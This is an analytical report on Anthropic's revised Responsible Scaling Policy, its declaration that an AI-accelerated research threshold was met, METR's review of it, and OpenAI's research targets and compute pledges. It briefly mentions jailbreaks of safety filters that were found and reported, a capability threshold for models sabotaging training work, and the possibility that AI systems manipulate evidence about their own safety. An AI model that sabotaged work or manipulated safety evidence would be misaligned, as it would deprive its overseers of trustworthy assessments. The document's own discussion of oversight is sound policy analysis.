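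People disagree about how strong the defences are. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented that someone could probably jailbreak any model with about ten hours of work, which would barely delay a serious attacker. Others replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards didn't cover at the time. The researchers behind that example later got past the biological filters too, in around 40 hours, and reported the weakness so that it could be fixed.

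Karnofsky considers the policy's effect on security more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes models harder to steal. But he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it more broadly. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. In May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude such employees. The company said the threats ASL-3 addressed didn't call for that protection, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

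### When the next level looked two years away

Two higher thresholds posed a much harder problem. One was for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and the other for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. People generally took the policy to mean that once its models reached either threshold, Anthropic would have to protect their weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky reports that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

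Suppose the protection takes five years to put in place. If the capability arrives in 2028, Anthropic should have begun in 2023, the year it made the promise, but if it arrives in 2040, the company can wait until 2035. Under the shorter timeline, Anthropic could no longer work towards the promise gradually and had to either break it or pause.

Anthropic and Karnofsky both cite a RAND report that describes Security Level 5 as "currently not possible". This is weaker support than it seems, because Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, equate the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's Level 4, one step lower. Habryka, otherwise one of the rewrite's main critics, provides better support. He had repeatedly told Anthropic's staff that they couldn't defend the company against state-backed hackers, and he says almost all of them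 dismissed the idea.

The forecast's contribution to the rewrite is less clear. Karnofsky says he was mainly correcting design flaws and that unilateral promises to pause were never a good idea, so he would probably have wanted a looser policy even on a long timeline. But he also called the change urgent, partly because the last chance to make it might come fairly soon. The forecast therefore explains the timing of the change better than its direction. Karnofsky doesn't put a number on the "reasonable probability" or explain how the leaders arrived at it. Outsiders can't tell how much longer the timeline would have had to be for Anthropic to keep the old policy.

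### Pressure to find that a model was below the line

Karnofsky describes the effects of having a promise that the company didn't expect to keep. Although the forecast had made the deadline seem closer, staff planned for ASL-4 with less urgency than they had for ASL-3 because they saw no way to meet the deadline. They could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

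The other effect was on the company's assessment of its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, a major sacrifice that Karnofsky thought would bring the public little benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. In a later comment, he said he meant psychological pressure, not instructions from executives.

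Invented figures show how this pressure could affect even honest people. Suppose a company would lose $1 billion if it failed to declare a crossing and outsiders later found out. If declaring one costs $100 million in safeguards, the company does better to declare if it thinks a crossing is more than 10% likely. If declaring one means a pause that costs $800 million, it does better to stay silent until the probability passes 80%. The old policy required roughly the opposite, which was to assume a crossing unless staff could rule it out.

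Outsiders can't easily check whether the pressure affected any decision. Anthropic's subjective judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 is a poor test, because crossing the entry-level researcher threshold would have required only a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, and the company published a report on much the same subject anyway. The pressure should have been stronger at the higher thresholds, where crossing one could have meant a pause.

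### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
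| Helping expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and give policymakers proposals for detecting and responding to the threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Having the access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' capabilities and behaviour and on how staff monitor them | Make a strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
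| Automating or greatly speeding up the work of large research teams | Run exploratory security projects, keep central records of AI development, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that neither top states, company insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe, probably with security near Level 4 |

Anthropic now lists protection against state-backed theft among the measures it says it can't promise to follow alone. In a November 2026 securities filing, the company said that, based on expected progress, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

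Anthropic now uses the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap to push its safety work forward. Karnofsky had concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to a runner who goes faster by trying to beat a personal best than by trying to beat the world record. When setting the Roadmap's goals, staff asked whether the people who would do the work thought it was possible, and when the company might regret promising it. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it can't meet it.

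Early results show that at least some goals were achievable. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its exploratory security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It had given itself until January 2027 to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) marks this goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic decides for itself when it has met a goal, and finishing nearly three months early could mean that the team worked fast or that the goal was too easy. The company also postponed one security target in May.

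Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, including internal models that pose significant extra risks. In it, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Karnofsky expects staff to write more honestly when admitting a danger doesn't automatically stop the company's work. Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report both covers a model that could automate or greatly accelerate top research teams and omits information that matters for judging the risk. In April 2026 the company also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request a review.

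Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a comparable model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily wait.

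Anthropic's old policy required it to forecast its own capabilities, and the new one also requires it to forecast those of its rivals, about which it knows much less. Neither of the new policy's promises to delay applies if the evidence is unclear or if a strong competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic gives the second situation as its reason for changing the policy.

### Was it ever a commitment?

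Many of the critics agree that Anthropic couldn't keep the old policy. Habryka thinks the company was right to drop it but should never have published it, and should be held accountable for breaking a promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, the same image economists use for Odyssean guidance. He compares the change to a website promising never to share users' private messages, then rewriting its privacy policy a week later to allow it.

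*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he was only describing what the text required at the time, and that the approach always depended on governments turning it into regulation. He and Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, and by April 2026 the market's probability was about zero.

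Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened the policy's escape clause. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could also loosen them if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 rewrite required neither. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, but it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It relaxed its promise because it expected a competitive problem, before its own condition for doing so had been met.

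Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *TIME* a similar reason, saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Such a forecast can be partly self-fulfilling, because a rival that hears Anthropic won't wait has less reason to wait itself. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, I.M.J. McInnis, argued that Anthropic also influences the political climate it describes as an obstacle, and should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this argument, writing that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should push harder for it.

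The LessWrong user aysja objected to how Karnofsky dealt with the pressure on risk assessments. Aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate danger, that is a reason to doubt that it can govern itself, yet Anthropic responded by removing the pause as a consequence. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. In a second post, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

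Independent ratings are more favorable to Anthropic, at least compared with its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives it a B− for its safety framework, the highest of nine companies, and a C+ overall, the same as the previous winter. The index combines many indicators, so the overall grade could have stayed the same even if the rewrite made a difference. The old frameworks were not very strict either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared developers' policies with practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and found a median score of 18%. A framework that matched the best developer on each criterion would still have scored only 54%.

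Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to leaving in place a promise that Anthropic wouldn't honour. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that some newer policies make action depend on what competitors do, though that alone doesn't show that Anthropic's rewrite caused this.

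### Karnofsky's replies, and what they leave open

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise. But he points out that the company always had the right to revise the policy, and he says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also doubts that any frontier company would unilaterally pause to a significant degree because of such a policy, and so sees little harm in admitting that.

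He opposes a promise to pause mainly because a company may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks people would have accused the company of crying wolf if it had paused. He also believes that some competitors don't secretly want to slow down and would treat a pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a shared date for preparing safeguards wouldn't be enough to make those competitors cooperate.

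These are serious arguments against the old promise, but they don't explain why Anthropic kept making it for so long. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says that staff were discussing something like version 3 as early as January 2025, and Karnofsky was pushing for it by February. In May 2025 Anthropic still introduced its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked when the company had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and said that it had used them to recruit staff and dismiss critics. Thomas replied that there was no single moment of decision, but conceded that he and others had shown poor judgement in presenting the commitments as much firmer than they were.

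Karnofsky also hasn't fully explained what will make the Roadmap work. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to motivate people to meet its goals. But he wants outsiders to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz replies that people's anger over broken commitments was what enforced them. If outsiders become as forgiving as Karnofsky hopes, missing a goal will be less embarrassing, and people will have less motivation to meet it.

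It is also unclear what would make Anthropic stop. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document that he may adapt for publication. An official who wants to plan around Anthropic's behaviour would need to know those circumstances and how likely the company thinks they are.

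## Case report: a safety threshold declared met on expectation

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It didn't think its newest released model had reached that level. It based the decision on a forecast about the models it would build next, although safety frameworks usually require a test result.

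### Double the rate, against two baselines

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

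- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The rate must be double two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three model generations.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
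- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The second baseline makes the test harder to meet if progress was once unusually fast for ordinary reasons. The three-generation minimum prevents a single outstanding model from setting that baseline.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. The policy's example uses effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power. If training compute triples in a normal year and better methods make it three times as productive, effective compute grows 9-fold. A lab that doubled its rate would then gain 9 × 9 = 81-fold in one year. In general, an acceleration of r gives a yearly gain of 9^r, so a lab that went from 9-fold to 18-fold would have an acceleration of only about 1.3.

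### What the August report told the public

Anthropic had already struggled to show how much AI was speeding up its research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the company's February risk report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the company had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and asked for more leading indicators.

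The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since February. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company's best task-based tests were no longer informative because models scored near the top. Anthropic therefore relied more on other indicators, which it said pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

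In the less reassuring private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public statement was true, but it would also have been true if the acceleration had been 1.1. Going by the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 means a 76-fold yearly gain, which no available measurement could reliably distinguish from an 81-fold gain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the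 relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November alongside a broader study, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models.

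Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't surprise them. Their main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Yearly gain on the policy's example |
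|---|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Bottom of its 95% interval | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| Top of its 95% interval | 2.8 | 470-fold |
| AECI with other developers' models included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Policy threshold | 2 | 81-fold |

The last column is only an illustration, because AECI doesn't measure effective compute directly. The interval understates the uncertainty, since it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

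Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. A lasting change in pace looks more likely when unreleased internal models are included. Outsiders who saw only the public models would have had much weaker grounds for expecting the threshold to be met.

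METR's comparison also differs slightly from the policy's because its baseline was Anthropic's rate over 19 months, while the policy also refers to the fastest extended stretch. If that stretch had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR acknowledged that the historical rate might have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four public measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A baseline that starts before such models were common is probably slower than one that starts after.

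The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the rate over its old level. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

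Another question under the policy is whether acceleration is likely to continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Altogether, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

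Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them as protecting commercially sensitive material that might help competitors speed up. That is a serious reason, because publishing such material could intensify the race that the policy is meant to make safer. But the redactions also require readers to trust METR, whose staff know that they could lose future access if they criticise redactions. METR took no payment. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

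METR had more freedom in its November review than in its October review of a different part of the risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. In November, METR could share its main conclusions freely and state which important evidence Anthropic had removed. But partway through the November review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

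### Cotra's case that Anthropic had already crossed

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 6 November 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Cotra may disagree only slightly with the researchers who leaned the other way, because they were judging the situation in mid-July and Cotra was using results up to October.

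Cotra also worked out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. In the policy's example, if training compute still triples each year, an 81-fold gain requires methods to improve 27-fold. Methods normally improve threefold a year, so this is three years of progress in one. Cotra allows for a range of two to three years of progress.

Better methods come from researchers' work and from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so with the same computing power, the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate would then take four times as much labour, and tripling it nine times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's guess for the current speed-up was about tenfold.

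Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, an average of 12, in informal Slack polls that they answered by choosing an emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the match adds little support to an estimate that already depends on a simple model. Cotra nonetheless used the estimate in a naive extrapolation that gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The most direct challenge to METR's view of the cause came on 28 November. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli used a model in which

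software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

If AI quadruples the effective amount of labour while experiment compute stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples experiment compute, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The argument shows what a company would have reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what Anthropic bought. If Anthropic made any purchases because AI had made its researchers faster, AI would also be an indirect cause of those purchases. The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 40% might be enough. Tadepalli's point matters more for policy because, if it is correct, limits on experiment compute would slow AI progress more effectively.

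### Three versions of a securities filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. Its original filing, dated 26 October, warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In the 10 November version, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It kept the admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration, but removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

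The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic said that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model didn't seem close to replacing its research staff. As Zinner notes, the card and the filing are compatible, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic hasn't said what changed in the eight days between "may imminently meet" and "have met", which future models it had in mind, or when it expected them.

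A securities filing is unusual evidence of what a company believes. Investors can sue over a misleading one, so Anthropic had a strong reason to disclose the acceleration, perhaps even before it was sure of it. Fast progress could also make its shares more attractive. A declaration also supported the public argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had urged the industry on 12 September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

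The declaration also had much milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy, when crossing a higher threshold could have meant a pause. Karnofsky had expected franker reporting after the policy change. The November filing fits that prediction, though the legal duty to inform investors could explain it just as well.

### Why a company might act on an expectation

Researchers can detect faster progress in benchmark scores only after they have built the improved models. Suppose progress doubles its pace on 1 January 2026 and the safeguards take nine months to build. A company that waits for a full year of results confirms the change in January 2027 and finishes the safeguards in October 2027. A company that expects the change and starts work in April 2026 finishes in January 2027. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it grows 27-fold in the nine months between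 the two finishing dates.

The actual delay was similar. Anthropic's AECI scores began rising faster around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. By then Anthropic had used the faster-improving models in its own research.

The policy doesn't specify how likely or how soon a doubling must be to count as expected, which makes acting on an expectation harder to defend. It is unclear whether a 40% chance of a doubling within six months would meet the threshold, or whether certainty of a doubling in 2030 would. Anthropic had written in its roadmap that AI could plausibly speed up the work of top research teams dramatically as soon as early 2027, but it didn't treat that forecast as enough.

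The wording is also ambiguous because "expect" could refer to the current pace, before anyone has finished measuring it, or to the pace of future models. Anthropic used the second meaning in November. If it had used that meaning in August, it might well have declared the threshold met then, since its private estimate was just below 2 and it believed its own models were helping to sustain the faster pace. It had some reason to wait, because it thought the estimate was probably too high, but outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard in both months.

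A company with this much discretion can declare the threshold met when it is convenient, and nobody outside can show that it should have done so sooner. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence. A less drastic remedy would be for the company to define the threshold as, say, a 50% chance of a doubling within six months, and to give dated forecasts to an outside evaluator. METR has already seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It could later publish how accurate they were without revealing how the company built the model.

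### What Anthropic then had to do

The policy pairs the threshold with security research, central record-keeping, alignment tests and jailbreak work, which Anthropic had already planned and partly finished. Meeting the threshold didn't require the company to pause training or delay a release. The records matter more as Claude speeds up Anthropic's work, because the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", as it warned investors. It plans to use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems.

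The most likely new obligation is outside review. Anthropic says that risk reports on this work will be subject to review by at least one "disinterested" outside expert, and its review rules refer to "highly capable" models, which it defines by this threshold. But it declared the threshold met because of models it doesn't yet have, and judged that its newest released model falls short. It isn't clear whether the obligation starts with the next report or with the first model that meets the threshold.

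The stricter measures are still recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. They include controls strong enough that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. A developer would also have to allow for the possibility that AI systems had manipulated the evidence about their own safety, since those systems might by then be doing much of the risk analysis.

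By 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. A government that had planned to act when a leading developer crossed this line would have had to find the news in an amended share prospectus, which gave no date for the models that had prompted the determination.

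## Company conduct: dated targets, computing contracts and proposed joint limits

Anthropic's declaration cost it little money. Developers also use forecasts to make much more expensive decisions, such as ordering computing power years ahead, and those decisions are harder to fake.

### OpenAI's four-year safety pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, and justified the pledge with a forecast that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit researchers, and few other employers could offer them so many chips.

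The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine reported that month, citing about six people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to a fifth and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

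OpenAI therefore seems to have broken the part of the pledge that it fully controlled, though the forecast behind the pledge could still come true. Company politics may have contributed, since Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Outsiders can't tell whether the team went short of chips because of that dispute or because OpenAI wanted them for its products.

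The promised computing power would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total over time. If the total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of it by July 2027. A promise of a fifth of each year's capacity would have grown along with the models the team was supposed to make safe.

### An automated intern by September

In October 2025 Altman announced two more dates. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called both goals central to the company's research. In a post on X he described them as internal goals that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach.

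OpenAI's targets of an AI research intern by 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 were forecasts of the company's own work, and Altman was careful not to promise them. They were also useful for raising money. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, noted that OpenAI completed a restructuring the same day that opened new ways to raise capital. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the targets alongside a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power.

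The targets also seem to have organised work inside the company. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made the automated researcher its "North Star" and was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) to build it. The intern target was an awkward recruiting message. In July, at a conference where young AI PhDs were queuing at the company's booth, OpenAI's Noam Brown told the news site The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

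On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target, a research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how much work the agents did, and OpenAI warned that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much.

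Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for this because it has the intern work under human direction, so a system that needs frequent help could still qualify.

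However, the result is more credible than most self-assessments. Heaven had reported the "few days" standard in March, so OpenAI didn't invent it in September to fit what it had built. METR's 27-hour time horizon for public models also supports the result, since it means they succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person about three working days.

The March 2028 target will matter more to outsiders, because security planners and others already cite it. OpenAI could make it easier to judge by stating now what share of week-long research tasks the system must finish without help, and by letting someone else grade the results. The target also has a broader purpose than the 2023 pledge. OpenAI promised the Superalignment team chips to build an automated alignment researcher, but it now plans a general researcher, which it says could also work on alignment.

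### Ordering computing power years ahead

A computing contract is harder for a company to abandon than a research target, which it can miss with few consequences. A developer starts by forecasting what its models will be able to do in two or three years. From this it estimates how many customers will pay for them and how much computing power those customers will use, adds what its own researchers need, and signs contracts for the total. Its suppliers then have to find buildings, electricity and chips. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Nesov expected most units of one Nvidia system announced for 2027 to be installed only in 2029.

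Dario Amodei said at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025 that if Anthropic orders too little computing power, it has to turn customers away to its competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it and could, in the extreme case, go bankrupt. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more, given how soon Amodei expected extremely powerful AI. Amodei replied that he was much less sure how quickly revenue would follow, and that a company that bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in annual revenue could be ruined if it earned $800 billion.

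Anthropic's revenue then grew 12-fold in a year, to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In an amended share prospectus dated 2 November, the company reported an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Companies usually rent at short notice because they ordered too little in advance, so Anthropic had probably underestimated demand. OpenAI, by contrast, overestimated demand for ChatGPT. The Information reported in July that the chatbot was only then approaching a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI had hoped to reach that number.

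Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic would take in that much in about four and a half years if revenue grew by 10% a quarter, and in less than two years if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it had just done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cash at $131 billion, so it can't meet these commitments without a lot of growth or new investment. Mowshowitz also concluded from the October version of the filing that the core business plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments therefore depends partly on whether its forecast of AI capabilities is right.

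An example with invented numbers shows how a lab might weigh the two errors. A unit of computing power costs $1 billion if the lab orders it two years ahead and $1.8 billion if it rents at short notice. Each unit that customers use brings in $2.5 billion, and unused units bring in nothing. Customers will want either 30 units or 100.

| Order placed two years ahead | Profit if customers want 30 units | Profit if customers want 100 units |
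|---|---|---|
| 30 units | $45 billion | $94 billion |
| 100 units | −$25 billion | $150 billion |

Ordering too much costs the lab $70 billion compared with the right order, and ordering too little costs it $56 billion. On average, the large order is better if the probability of high demand is above 70/126, or 56%. This threshold is the cost-loss ratio again, because the lab pays $1 billion per unit now to avoid paying $1.8 billion later. If no one has spare capacity to rent, each missing unit costs the lab $2.5 billion in revenue, and the threshold falls to 1/2.5, or 40%.

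A lab could therefore place the large order even if it put the probability of high demand below 50%. A lab with only $20 billion in cash might refuse the same order even if it put the probability at 70%, because it couldn't survive a $25 billion loss. So a computing contract doesn't reveal a company's median date.

### Whether spending makes the forecasts come true

Computing contracts are the most obvious way an AI forecast can become self-fulfilling, because more chips allow larger training runs and more experiments. But more chips don't always lead to the predicted progress.

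OpenAI's record shows that progress had causes besides money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's models improved little in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, about when developers were turning to these methods. New ideas seem to have mattered a great deal, though researchers also needed chips to find them and to train models with them.

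Accidental delays could provide better evidence of whether spending helps make forecasts come true. Suppose two labs believe the same forecast and place the same orders, but an electricity supply problem delays one lab's datacentre by a year. If that lab also reaches the predicted capability a year late, spending helped make the forecast come true. If both labs reach it at the same time, the forecasters were probably right about where research was heading. Forecasters could also give one date for the planned amount of computing power and another for half of it. The gap between the dates would show how much the forecast depends on people believing it enough to buy the chips.

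### A shared limit based on perplexity

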